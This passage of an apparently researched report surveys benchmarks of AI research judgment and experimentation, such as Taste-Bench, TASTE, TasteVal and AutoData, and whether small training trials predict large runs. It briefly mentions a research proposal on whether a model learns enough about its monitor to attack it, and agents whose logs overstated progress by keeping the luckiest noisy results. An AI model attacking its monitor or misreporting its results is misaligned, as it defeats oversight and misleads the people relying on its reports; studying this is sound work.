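Models may be recalling answers here too. The programming tasks come from public software projects, so a model may have seen the developers' eventual solutions in training, and METR's transcripts have been public since October 2025. But recall would usually raise scores, so it cannot easily explain why they are low. The more important limit is the age of the models, since the 14 tested included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 but not stronger successors such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

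Pan and colleagues also tried to teach this judgment to Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller model with downloadable weights. They told one copy which option had turned out better and had it write out its reasoning, then trained another copy to produce the same reasoning without being told. The trained copy's score rose from 30.0 to 47.9 percent on programming questions from tasks absent from its training. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56.9 percent. The main training took about two hours on one A100 chip for each of two versions, again far below the cap in MIRI's draft treaty.

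The trained model's advice also helped another agent complete programming tasks. On 41 new tasks, the agent succeeded 14.6 percent of the time without advice, 33.7 percent with the model's advice, and 39.0 percent with advice that was always right. But the researchers had already found the important decisions in earlier runs of the same tasks, so the agent got advice where it was likely to matter. An engineer on a new training run would first have to notice the decisions.

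### Agreeing with experts

Despite its similar name, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a separate test of whether models prefer the same proposals for AI safety research as experienced researchers do. It was a project of Anthropic and its fellowship program. One proposal was to measure whether a model learns enough about the system monitoring it to attack that system more effectively.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. At first the researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time. They then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Baig and colleagues kept the 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart. They estimated human performance by checking these preferences against scores from researchers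 who had not taken part in the same discussion, and found 77 percent agreement.

Claude Fable 5 agreed with the experts on 60 percent of the pairs. The other 18 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way. Fable 5 scored 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. That implies it got only about a quarter of the remaining 18 pairs right, which looks more like a systematic bias than a lack of knowledge. The models tended to favor whichever proposal answered its question more directly, although they were told not to focus on that.

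Models are less able to rely on memory in TASTE than in most such tests, because the proposals were new and Baig and colleagues share the experts' preferences only on request. But nobody carried out the proposals, so the test cannot show whether the experts were right. In the recorded discussions, 23 percent of disagreements came from different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave, and 21 percent came from different views of how much importance, feasibility and novelty should count. A model that disagreed with the experts might therefore have better expectations, or just different priorities. A model that agreed with them may still be wrong, since the experts in Wen and colleagues' study predicted results no better than chance.

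Baig and colleagues use preferences because much safety research produces no result that anyone can score. Pretraining engineers can usually score their results by measuring the loss, but some of their decisions, such as Hugging Face's choice to keep 10 percent code, involve preferences that no proxy run could settle.

Other tests compare models' judgments with what the research community later did. Baig and colleagues mention attempts to measure taste by how quickly papers gather citations. In one such attempt, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 compared 38 papers on reinforcement learning from early 2024. All three predicted the citation rates about equally badly, even though the papers were old enough that the models may have seen them in training. The test had no human comparison, and citations measure attention as well as quality.

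In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models reached only 18 percent of the human level at matching the researchers' ideas. They chose many of the same tasks and methods but rarely proposed the same concrete plans. This test also measures agreement with a research community, and a plan that nobody pursued might still have worked.

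### When more reasoning helps

Taste-Bench and TASTE results differ on whether models judge better when they reason for longer. On Taste-Bench, raising reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting changed GPT-5.6 Sol's score by −0.2 points and GPT-5.6 Luna's by +2.2. On TASTE, Fable 5's score rose from 48 percent at low effort to 60 percent at maximum effort.

Part of the difference may lie in where the evidence is. Everything a TASTE judge needs to know about a proposal is on the page, and careful reading helps. Misreading alone caused 17 percent of the human experts' disagreements. In many Taste-Bench questions, the deciding fact comes from work that nobody has done yet, so a model can't find it by thinking longer. Pan and colleagues favor this explanation, but it can't account for the whole difference, because more reasoning barely helped even when the deciding fact was already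 in the record. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.1 percent on those questions at the lowest reasoning setting and 79.7 at the highest.

The choice of models may matter more. Fable 5 was the only one of five models to improve in both formats of TASTE, and GPT-5.6 Sol was among the other four. Bansal and colleagues found a similar split among newer models. More reasoning raised Opus 5.5's R² from 0.35 to 0.49 and also helped Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, but it did little for two weaker models. If only recent models can use extra reasoning well, the flat result on Taste-Bench may not hold for today's best models. Chance could also have contributed, since Fable 5's gain on TASTE was about 11 of 92 pairs.

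### Reading the start of a training run

The test closest to an engineer's work on a frontier training run uses real training logs. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, collected 682 runs, most of them small by frontier standards. They showed models the first 20 percent of each run with its settings, description and code, and asked them to predict the rest. For a single run, the score is

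skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of repeating the last value)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and one that does no better than repeating the last value scores 0. On pretraining runs, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.70. A curve-fitting program given no information about the experiment scored 0.66, so most of this skill is extrapolation from a smooth curve.

Some predictions require knowing what a setting does. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models themselves, so the language models forecasting the results could not have recalled them. The researchers froze the embeddings partway through half of the runs, after the part the forecasters could see. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly named the run with the lower final loss in all 36 pairs of frozen and unfrozen runs. GPT-5.6 Sol also predicted that freezing would raise the loss by 0.098, close to the measured 0.116. But every pair involves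 the same change, repeated with different learning rates, schedules and random seeds, so the 36 correct answers amount to one fairly easy judgment. When the runs differed in how long the learning rate took to fall at the end, Opus 5 was right in 73 percent of pairs.

Models can also help decide which trials deserve more compute. Zhao and colleagues replayed ten groups of public pretraining runs and let GPT-5.6 Sol pick one run from each group to continue after the first 20 percent of training. On average, its picks ended very close to the best final loss. Continuing whichever runs were ahead at that point would have required at least 50 percent more training to match this result. The models may have seen some of these public logs during their own training, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 still scored 0.74 on 129 newer runs, so recall probably doesn't explain much of their forecasting skill.

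Language models were much worse at predicting which runs would fail. The researchers mixed 100 runs that failed with 200 similar ones that stayed healthy. Shortly before a failure, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rated the failing run as riskier than a healthy one about three times in four, which is too unreliable for an alarm. With one false alarm allowed for every five healthy runs, language models caught 36 percent of the failures, while a simpler statistical method caught 41 percent.

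No human engineers took this test, and they might have done no better than the models. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the logged curve gives little warning, which is consistent with the K2 team's experience of getting ten steps of warning from the gradient. They also point out that researchers seldom write up failures, so the models had less to learn from.

Giving the models more information helped more than giving them more tools. Showing GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of three related runs cut its error on loss curves by 39 percent. Letting models write code and search the literature made little difference in most cases. According to Bansal and colleagues, *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) also found that records of past experiments improve predictions. That study used runs its own researchers had carried out.

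## Experiments in which models learn by running trials

On Taste-Bench, models did no better than guessing when the deciding evidence appeared only after further work. An engineer in that position runs a trial, and a model working as an agent can do the same. To relearn engineering judgment this way, a model has to write code, choose trials that will settle a question, and draw the right conclusions from the results.

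### Separating judgment from coding

Most tests of research agents measure these skills together with programming. *TasteVal*, which Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn developed at P-Zero Research, splits the work between two agents. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words and never writes or runs experiment code. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 (a high-end AI chip) and reports the results without interpreting them. Other language models screen the messages in both directions and send back any description so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions, and any report that suggests what to try next.

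Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight tasks from scratch and keep them private, so no model can have read a solution. The tasks include choosing pretraining data, pretraining small language models, fine-tuning, and making a model resist hostile prompts.

They did publish one task that they left out of the test, in which the Researcher chooses a data mixture. The Researcher picks 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages to train a model with 33.5 million parameters. The score is the model's average loss on cleaner text, with every language counting equally. The pool holds about 1.5 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu. Sampling in proportion to the pool would give Zulu about 1.2 million tokens. An equal split would give it 55.5 million, with each Zulu page repeated between four and five times. In the published example, the Researcher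 tries the equal split first and asks for the loss in each language. If the loss on Zulu is high, the cause might be the repetition or the quality of the pages, and the Researcher has to decide which explanation is worth testing.

Each run is limited to 40 hours of chip time and 120 hours of wall-clock time, and experiments run one at a time. The Researcher sees how each solution scores on one set of held-out data, but the final result comes from a second, hidden set.

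For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers with experience in the subject of their task, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each one to spend 4 to 16 hours reading the literature first. The experts then directed the same Coder on the same budget, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. At least two experts attempted each task. The comparison favors the experts because it uses their best attempt on each task but the models' average over six attempts. But the experts were new to these particular problems, whereas an engineer at an AI company may have worked on the same series of models for years.

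### The compute multiplier

The main measure in TasteVal is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needed to reach a score / chip hours the model needed to reach it

If the best expert took all 40 hours to reach her final score and a model reached the same score in 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model's final score is lower than the expert's, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. A model that finishes its 40 hours at a score the expert reached in 10 has a multiplier of 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn average the multipliers with a geometric mean, so multipliers of 2 and 0.5 on two tasks average to 1. They compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5 and then convert the result to expert units, because a direct comparison with the expert would ignore any progress a model made beyond the expert's final score.

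| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score (best expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |

With a multiplier of 2.30, Opus 5.5 would typically match the best expert's 40 hours of experiments in about 17. Its runs cost $282 on average, including chip time and the fees for all the agents, while the experts' runs cost $9,123, including their pay. The intervals are wide because multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks, and there are only eight tasks (seven for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, which each refused one). Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any single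 model's figure. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before that.

Final scores have grown much more slowly. They are measured on a scale where a deliberately naive solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1. The models' scores have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant acceleration. The two trends are compatible because progress on a task usually flattens out. Suppose an expert reaches 0.95 after 20 hours and 1.00 after 40. A model that stays 0.05 ahead of her throughout will reach 1.00 at hour 20, half the time she needs, so it gets a multiplier of 2 with a final score of only 1.05. Models have become much faster at matching what a good researcher can achieve in a week or so, but they do not get far beyond it. For a state that wanted to catch up after a halt with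 few chips, speed would matter more than exceeding the best expert's score.

Trials like these would also fall below the reporting threshold in MIRI's draft treaty. Forty hours on one H100 uses at most about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a seventieth of that threshold.

A retained model could still get better at choosing trials after the halt, because more thinking helps and the 40 hours do not include the model's own thinking. Opus 5 had a multiplier of 0.58 at its low reasoning setting, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at the highest. Jaffe and Sherburn then made it keep working between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. On six tasks this improved its efficiency by a further 38 percent, although the interval includes no improvement. The model began to write down numerical predictions before seeing results and to list beforehand the conditions under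 which it would stop an experiment. Longer reasoning barely helped on Taste-Bench, but a model that can run experiments can use the extra thought to plan a test that will supply a fact it is missing.

### How the models experiment

Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per run and the experts about 49. The experts usually changed one thing at a time and cancelled about five experiments per run, compared with one or two for Opus 5.5. Fable 5.1 tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, so it rarely abandoned an idea partway.

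The models handled noise worse than the experts did. Two training runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the computer's random choices, end with slightly different scores. The strongest experts measured this spread in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than it. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. If the spread is 0.02 and a change appears to help by 0.01, a model that has not measured the spread may build its next several experiments on that change.

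METR (2026) set agents to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. They started from a record of about 86 seconds. The older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both appeared to make steady progress, but when METR reran their final versions, neither was faster than the starting point, because the models had kept the luckiest of many noisy results. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though smaller than those recorded in their logs.

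METR also estimated the budget at which people would become a better investment than agents. Gaining another 1 percent of speed costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. By that measure, the agents stopped being competitive somewhere between $0 and $3,000, and spending more on them brought little further improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* compares these sums with an estimated $250,000 of human effort on the contest, and notes that METR had not tested newer models such as Opus 5. On four TasteVal tasks, however, Opus 5.5 did better than the experts at lower cost throughout the range that Jaffe and Sherburn observed.

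Choosing trials well partly depends on predicting their results, since there is little point in running an experiment whose outcome is already clear. Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 experiments from the TasteVal runs and asked models to predict each score from a description of the experiment and the earlier experiments and scores in that run. They divided the error of each prediction by the typical change from one score to the next. If scores in a run usually move by 0.02 and a prediction is off by 0.01, the error is 0.5. Repeating the last score gives an average error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because the same experiment gives different scores when repeated. They estimated this minimum by running 24 experiments nine times each. The models have closed about half the gap between 0.61 and 0.21, which puts their error near 0.41. At the current rate,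 they would close 90 percent of it by late 2030. So models still have to run many experiments whose results a better-informed judge could have predicted.

A trial can also run correctly without producing evidence about its hypothesis. Kanke had models propose experiments from recent papers, and reviewers (also language models) judged whether each result gave any evidence about the hypothesis. Among experiments that ran soundly, they judged that 74 percent of those from GPT-6.1 Sol did, compared with 38 percent of those from the smaller GPT-6 Luna. Different models also proposed the same ideas. For a paper on faster text generation, four large models each worked once alone and once as a team, and all eight attempts began with the same check of the paper's argument for correctness. Running many copies of a retained model would therefore add less variety than hiring the same number of researchers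 with different backgrounds.

None of the models invented anything on TasteVal. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model with web access compare 540 final submissions with the literature. It classed them as tuned versions of known recipes, combinations of known parts, or designs that changed a known part. It found no part that was new to the literature, either in these submissions or in about 1,600 experiments from the best runs. The experts also invented nothing in their 40 hours, and 92 percent of their submissions used only known recipes and parts, so the test is weak evidence about whether people are more inventive than models. A team rebuilding what existed before a halt could do much of the work with known parts.

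### Knowing a method and using it

In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed agents as they learned to choose training data. Unlike TasteVal, their benchmark, Curation-Bench, does not separate judgment from coding, but coding was not much of an obstacle, since the agents caused fewer than ten crashes in more than 500 rounds.

In the main task, the agent selects 10,000 examples from a pool of 665,000, most of which pair an image with questions and answers. The benchmark fine-tunes a model with seven billion parameters on the selection, using the same settings each round, and reports its scores on eight tests. The agent then revises its selection, for ten rounds in all.

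The model averaged 28.8 before fine-tuning and 37.1 after training on the whole pool. Claude Code, an agent running Claude Opus 4.7, reached 33.7 on average, which is 59 percent of the possible gain from 1.5 percent of the data:

(33.7 − 28.8) / (37.1 − 28.8) = 0.59

Subsets chosen by two published methods designed for this kind of data scored 33.3 and 33.2. A third method, which uses about as much computing as the agent's ten rounds, scored 33.6. OpenAI's Codex agent reached 33.3, and agents running two Chinese models with downloadable weights reached 33.2 and 32.8. The agents had an advantage because their scores are the best of ten rounds on the same eight tests they had been watching. Kang and colleagues partly allow for this by comparing the agents with the best of ten random selections, which scored 32.5. In a separate task, the agent filtered data for pretraining a small model that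 matches images with captions. Its filtered data scored 0.166, compared with 0.147 for the best standard filter and 0.134 for unfiltered data.

The agents got these results with a narrow search. In one Claude Code session, after the second round the agent changed only how many examples came from each source. When it raised one photo collection from 2,500 examples to 3,000, the score fell from 33.63 to 32.95, and the agent noted that the increase was too large. The drop may have been due to chance, since random selections of the same size scored between 31.5 and 32.5. In a Codex session, three of the ten rounds did little more than change the random seed.

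Kang and colleagues then tried four ways of widening the search. They gave some agents a list of strategies to consider. Others got short cards summarizing research papers, each with advice on when to use or avoid the method. In a stricter version, the agent had to justify each round with evidence from earlier results. In the strictest, the agent had to take a specific method from a card in every round, adapt it to the task and run it.

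| Guidance for the agent | Average score | Best score | Rounds that tried a new type of strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7 | 34.0 | 27% |
| List of strategies | 33.8 | 34.0 | 43% |
| Cards summarizing papers | 33.6 | 33.7 | 38% |
| Rule: justify each round with evidence | 32.9 | 33.3 | 34% |
| Rule: adapt a published method each round | 34.0 | 34.9 | 67% |

With the optional reading, the agents mentioned more sophisticated methods in their plans but mostly kept adjusting quotas and lengths. Kang and colleagues conclude that "the bottleneck is not knowledge". Once the agents had a strategy that worked, making another small adjustment took less work and was safer than building something new.

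The session that reached 34.9 shows the effect of requiring the agent to adapt a method. Its first five adaptations all scored below its random baseline of 32.19, and an agent without that requirement would probably have gone back to adjusting sources. The agent then kept the examples on which the model had the highest loss, reasoning that the model could learn the most from them, and scored 33.71. It noticed that results on two of the eight tests had become worse, and suspected that some high-loss examples were hard only because they were garbled. It tried examples of medium difficulty instead, and the score fell to 31.99. Two rounds later, it went back to the high-loss examples but removed those whose answers had the highest loss, and scored 34.86. Published subsets ten times as large scored lower, at 34.5 and 34.1.

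This experiment separates having codified knowledge from using it. The agents with optional cards and those that had to adapt a method both had summaries of the literature, so more information cannot explain why the second group searched much more widely. An experienced engineer might have sensed that changing the source ratios further would help little and that it was time to try something harder. Part of that judgment could be written down as instructions that a model could follow. But people had to notice that the agents were stuck before they could write the rule, and the rule did not specify which method would work, which the agent learned from failed trials.

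The change in the agents' behavior is better established than the gain in scores. The sessions under the strictest rule ranged from 32.6 to 34.9, so the average of 34.0 depends heavily on one good session. The rule also came with other requirements, such as rotating between categories of method and keeping fuller notes, which Kang and colleagues did not test separately. It had a similar effect on Codex, which tried a new type of strategy in nine rounds out of ten instead of three and scored 34.3 instead of 33.5. Newer models may need less pushing. Opus 4.7 has a multiplier of only 0.50 on TasteVal, and before GPT-5.6 Sol, few submissions there changed a known method instead of just combining known parts.

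### The dispute over clean feedback

People who think that running trials can replace tacit knowledge can point to TasteVal, where Opus 5.5 beat the experts. It had never seen the tasks and could not have read the solutions, yet it needed less than half as much compute for its experiments as the best expert. By running experiments, the model made up for whatever unwritten skill the experts had brought from leading laboratories. The model abilities that matter for AI research are also growing fast and becoming harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' (2026) report for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

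METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI's own work, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. This evidence comes from real research, which is presumably messier than any benchmark. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its engineers were also working alongside the models, so the faster pace does not show that the models could manage without them.

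One objection is that these tasks are unlike frontier work because they have a clean score and quick feedback. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks whose scoring has little noise and typically takes under ten minutes, and they list this among the reasons the multiplier may overstate models' judgment. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that its own tests are also cleaner than most real work. Agents did worse on its messier tasks, and their performance fell substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying only on an automatic test.

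Developers improve models largely by reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the answer, so models may be especially good at the tasks that are easiest to score. A result from METR's November update, relayed in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), is consistent with this. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of them useful.

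Jaffe and Sherburn tested the objection. For four of their tasks, they told the Researcher that a hidden score existed but not how it worked, and removed the data and results that would have revealed it. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had not worked under the same restriction, so the figures understate how the models would compare with people who had. In nearly every run the models built their own test. Opus 5 often used public data similar to what it guessed was in the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on training data it had set aside, and the results often predicted the hidden score poorly.

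If the halving is real, clean feedback explains much of the models' success but not all of it. Removing the score reduced both models' efficiency by about the same proportion, and the newer model was still about nine times as efficient as the older one. Progress on tasks with clean feedback therefore seems to carry over to tasks with somewhat less clean feedback. How far it carries over to frontier training depends on the decision being made.

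Choosing a data mixture is fairly close to what these benchmarks measure. A proxy run gives a loss and a set of test scores within a day or two, and any team can repeat it with another seed. METR's study of the speedrun lists small pretraining trials among the substitutes for measurements that take more resources, and notes that Muon, an optimizer invented for that contest, is now widely used. The final choice is less clear-cut when it depends on the model's intended use, as it did when Hugging Face decided how much code to include.

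Other decisions cannot be tested cheaply. METR notes that nobody may be able to measure accurately how well a pretraining method performs on a frontier model until after spending millions of dollars on training. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the speed-up at Anthropic rules out the view that a shortage of computing for experiments must already be holding back AI research, but that the shortage could still do so later. He adds that some improvements may appear only at larger scales of training. Anthropic also had access to its chips throughout, which a model working under a halt would not have.

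Loss spikes are even further from what the benchmarks test, since neither TasteVal nor Curation-Bench describes a task that involves rescuing an unstable run. Feedback on a rescue can be quick and clear. The K2 team often learned within a few dozen steps whether resuming from a checkpoint had worked. But each attempt tied up the chips that were training the team's largest model, and the result applied to that model at that moment. An agent could practice on small runs made unstable on purpose, like those in the study of rounding errors, but it would be learning to recognize faults that someone already knew how to cause.

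## Whether lessons from small trials hold in large training runs

An agent that practices on small training runs learns about large ones only if the two behave alike. Instabilities in small runs have to have the same causes as those in large runs, and candidate data mixtures have to rank in the same order at both scales.

### Large-run failures in small models

Teams that trained large models used to report failures that did not appear in smaller models with the same settings. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that two of these failures also appear in small models if the learning rate is high enough. In one, the scores that determine attention grow until the model attends to only a single token. Researchers had already seen this in a 22-billion-parameter vision model. In the other, which PaLM's engineers treated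 with z-loss, the output scores drift to very negative values. Wortsman and colleagues produced this failure in a 2.4-million-parameter model. The fixes used in large runs also worked in the small models.

They then tested whether small runs could predict a failure. They recorded the largest attention score in models of several sizes and noticed that every run whose score passed 10,000 diverged. They fitted a curve to these scores and predicted that the next size up, with 4.8 billion parameters, would pass 10,000 at a learning rate of 0.01. They trained that model and it diverged, and its largest score was close to the prediction.

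The same method revealed a poorly documented problem. Gradients shrink as models grow. The optimizer AdamW divides a running average of the gradients by their typical size plus a small constant, normally 1e-8, to avoid division by zero. Once the gradients are as small as the constant, the updates are only half as large as they should be. Lowering the constant to 1e-15 improved the 4.8-billion-parameter model. The shrinking gradients were visible in small runs, but someone who watched only the loss in those runs would have missed the problem.

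Wortsman and colleagues, however, studied slow divergence rather than sudden spikes. Researchers have produced spikes in far smaller systems. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives an example with two parameters and the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2. The points with zero loss form the floor of a valley whose walls are steeper in some places than in others. Where the walls are too steep for the learning rate, each step overshoots the floor. The loss rises tenfold within two steps, and then the parameters settle in a gentler part of the valley. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) reports a measure of steepness that matched the timing of spikes in small networks, including one trained on 50 images. An agent could repeat such experiments with very little compute, but it is still unknown whether spikes in large runs have this cause.

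### Depth, length, precision and hardware

*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (Wadell, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) describes MIST, a family of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters trained on molecules written as text. When the team moved to longer runs on more data, the loss jumped and did not recover. The team changed one suspected cause after another. The loss never spiked in models with fewer than ten layers, and spikes seemed more likely in deeper ones. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit arithmetic or between three generations of chips made no difference. A much lower learning rate prevented the spikes but left the model with a higher final loss. The team finally stabilized training by normalizing each layer's inputs and reducing the influence of older gradients on the optimizer.

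These models fill in hidden parts of a molecule, which is a different task from predicting the next word. The appendix reporting the tests also gives few counts. But the finding about depth has independent support. Wortsman and colleagues found that adding layers increased models' sensitivity to the learning rate faster than widening them did.

Ren, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *MSign*, offer an explanation. Each layer can enlarge a disturbance before passing it on. If every layer can enlarge some disturbance at least M times, and a (between 0 and 1) is the least degree to which neighboring layers amplify the same direction, then over L layers

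total amplification ≥ (aM)ᴸ / a

If aM is 1.1, (aM)ᴸ is about 2.6 for ten layers, 10 for 24 layers and 450 for 64 layers. In the failing runs, a few directions came to dominate each layer's weights, which raises M, and neighboring layers became more closely aligned, which raises a.

Ren and colleagues saw training collapse in all four of their models, which had 5 million, 40 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The smallest model could fail this way because it was deep and narrow, with 24 layers that were each 48 numbers wide. At the training speed they report, it took about ten hours to collapse, so an agent with TasteVal's 40 chip-hours could probably watch the failure and test a remedy. Their remedy, an optimizer called MSign, evens out the weights every 100 steps and prevented the collapse in all four models.

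The smallest model is a poor guide to when larger models collapse and how much the remedy slows their training. It collapsed near step 30,000 and the 40-million-parameter model near step 50,000, but the two largest collapsed by about step 3,000. MSign did not measurably slow the smallest model but slowed the others by 4.6 to 6.7 percent. Ren and colleagues had predicted less than 0.1 percent, using a formula that counts arithmetic but not the time chips spend exchanging data. They also describe their mechanism as sufficient but not necessary for failure, so other runs may fail for other reasons.

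In a small trial, run length is harder to imitate than model depth. In Wortsman and colleagues' experiments, the output scores diverged toward the end of training, and about half the spikes in *K2-Horizon*'s 32-billion-parameter run came after the first 40 percent of its steps. A short trial would end before then. Raising the learning rate can make some failures appear earlier, as it did in the study of rounding errors, but an engineer can't be sure that these are the failures her full run would have had.

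Evidence conflicts on whether more precise arithmetic helps. It did not help MIST, but it fixed the delayed failure in the output layer and StepFun's sudden jumps. The most likely explanation is that similar loss curves have different causes. A small trial can show whether precision matters for a fault in the small model, but the result may not apply to the next model whose loss spikes.

The number of chips seems to matter more than the type. A trial on one chip cannot reproduce the machine failures that repeatedly stopped the training of OPT-175B on about a thousand chips. Wadell and colleagues could process examples efficiently on 512 chips, but they chose 40 for their main run because the very large batches that kept 512 chips busy taught the model less per example.

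Some researchers now try to reproduce several pressures of a large run at once. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) combined 64 layers, 512 experts and ten times the normal learning rate to imitate the difficulties of such a run. The resulting model had 230 billion parameters, about 6 billion of them active for each token. It was a stand-in for something larger, but it was still far too big for an agent with one chip to train.

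### An agent's search for better training data

*AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether an agent's small trials with data carry over to large training runs. The agent wrote programs that choose training documents, tested each program on a small model, and revised it based on the result. The documents came from ClimbMix, a 400-billion-token collection that NVIDIA's engineers had already filtered and balanced. The programs had to pick 14.4 million of its 553 million documents, using features such as length, topic, variety of wording and predictability.

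The trial model had 125 million parameters and eight layers, fewer than any MIST model that spiked. Each trial trained it four times with different random seeds, and each run took about ten minutes on one H100 chip. A search of 200 trials took about 133 chip-hours, more than three times TasteVal's budget. Three language models each ran two searches, one to lower the loss and one to raise scores on 22 standard tests, and produced 1,200 programs in all.

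The program that lowered the loss most followed a rule that an experienced data engineer might well have written. It picked a third of the documents at random, to keep the collection broad. It chose the rest by comparing documents three at a time and usually keeping the highest-scoring one. Predictable text scored higher, but mainly if its wording was also varied, so that repetitive boilerplate did not score well.

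Meng and colleagues then used the best program from each kind of search to train larger models, without adjusting it. They measured loss in bits per byte of text.

| Parameters | Random choice from ClimbMix | Program tuned for loss | Program tuned for test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.9484 | 0.9475 | 0.9529 |
| 286 million | 0.8477 | 0.8473 | 0.8474 |
| 537 million | 0.7806 | 0.7802 | 0.7791 |
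| 897 million | 0.7346 | 0.7349 | 0.7334 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.7055 | 0.7065 | 0.7064 |

The better of the two programs beat random choice at the first four sizes, but by only 0.05 to 0.2 percent, and the advantage was gone at 1.3 billion parameters. Meng and colleagues report statistically significant gains up to 897 million parameters. This is true of the better program at each size, but the same program isn't always better. The program tuned for loss was already slightly worse than random choice at 897 million. The program tuned for test scores had a clearly worse loss at 125 million parameters but the best loss at the two middle sizes, so anyone who chose between the programs by their loss in the small model would have picked the wrong one for those sizes. On the standard tests, neither program was significantly better than random choice at any size.

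The programs did better against published methods. At 1.3 billion parameters, their loss was about 0.8 percent lower than with RegMix, which predicts good mixtures from many small runs, and about 6 percent lower than with a widely used quality filter. But those methods all did worse than random choice here, because the text in ClimbMix was already well chosen. The comparison also favors random choice because the text used to measure the loss came from ClimbMix, and any selection makes the training text less like that test text.

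So the agent's rules did carry over, but weakly and only for a while. The people who built ClimbMix had left few improvements for the agent to find. In the contest that Meng and colleagues took their setup from, switching from an older dataset to ClimbMix had cut training time by 27 percent.

### When small trials rank mixtures wrongly

Mathematics and code are harder to judge from small trials. In *Decouple Searching from Training*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 96 models with 1.7 billion parameters, each on 50 billion tokens of a different data mixture. They compared the models' test scores with those of proxy runs trained on far fewer tokens. A rank correlation of 1 means the proxy runs put the mixtures in the same order as the full runs, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

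| Skill | 2 billion tokens, all mixtures | 2 billion tokens, best quarter | 12 billion tokens, all mixtures | 12 billion tokens, best quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| Code | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | −0.20 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Li and colleagues conclude that tiny proxies fail on complex tasks such as mathematics and code, but in their results even the shortest proxies separated good mixtures for mathematics from bad ones. They did not separate the best from the merely good, which is the choice an engineer cares about. The best quarter contains only 24 mixtures, so the correlation of −0.20 there could easily be due to chance, and it was 0.26 when the researchers divided the data into 15 categories instead of seven. General ability had the lowest correlation overall, probably because the mixtures hardly differed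 on it. The final mixtures compared all scored between 58 and 60 percent.

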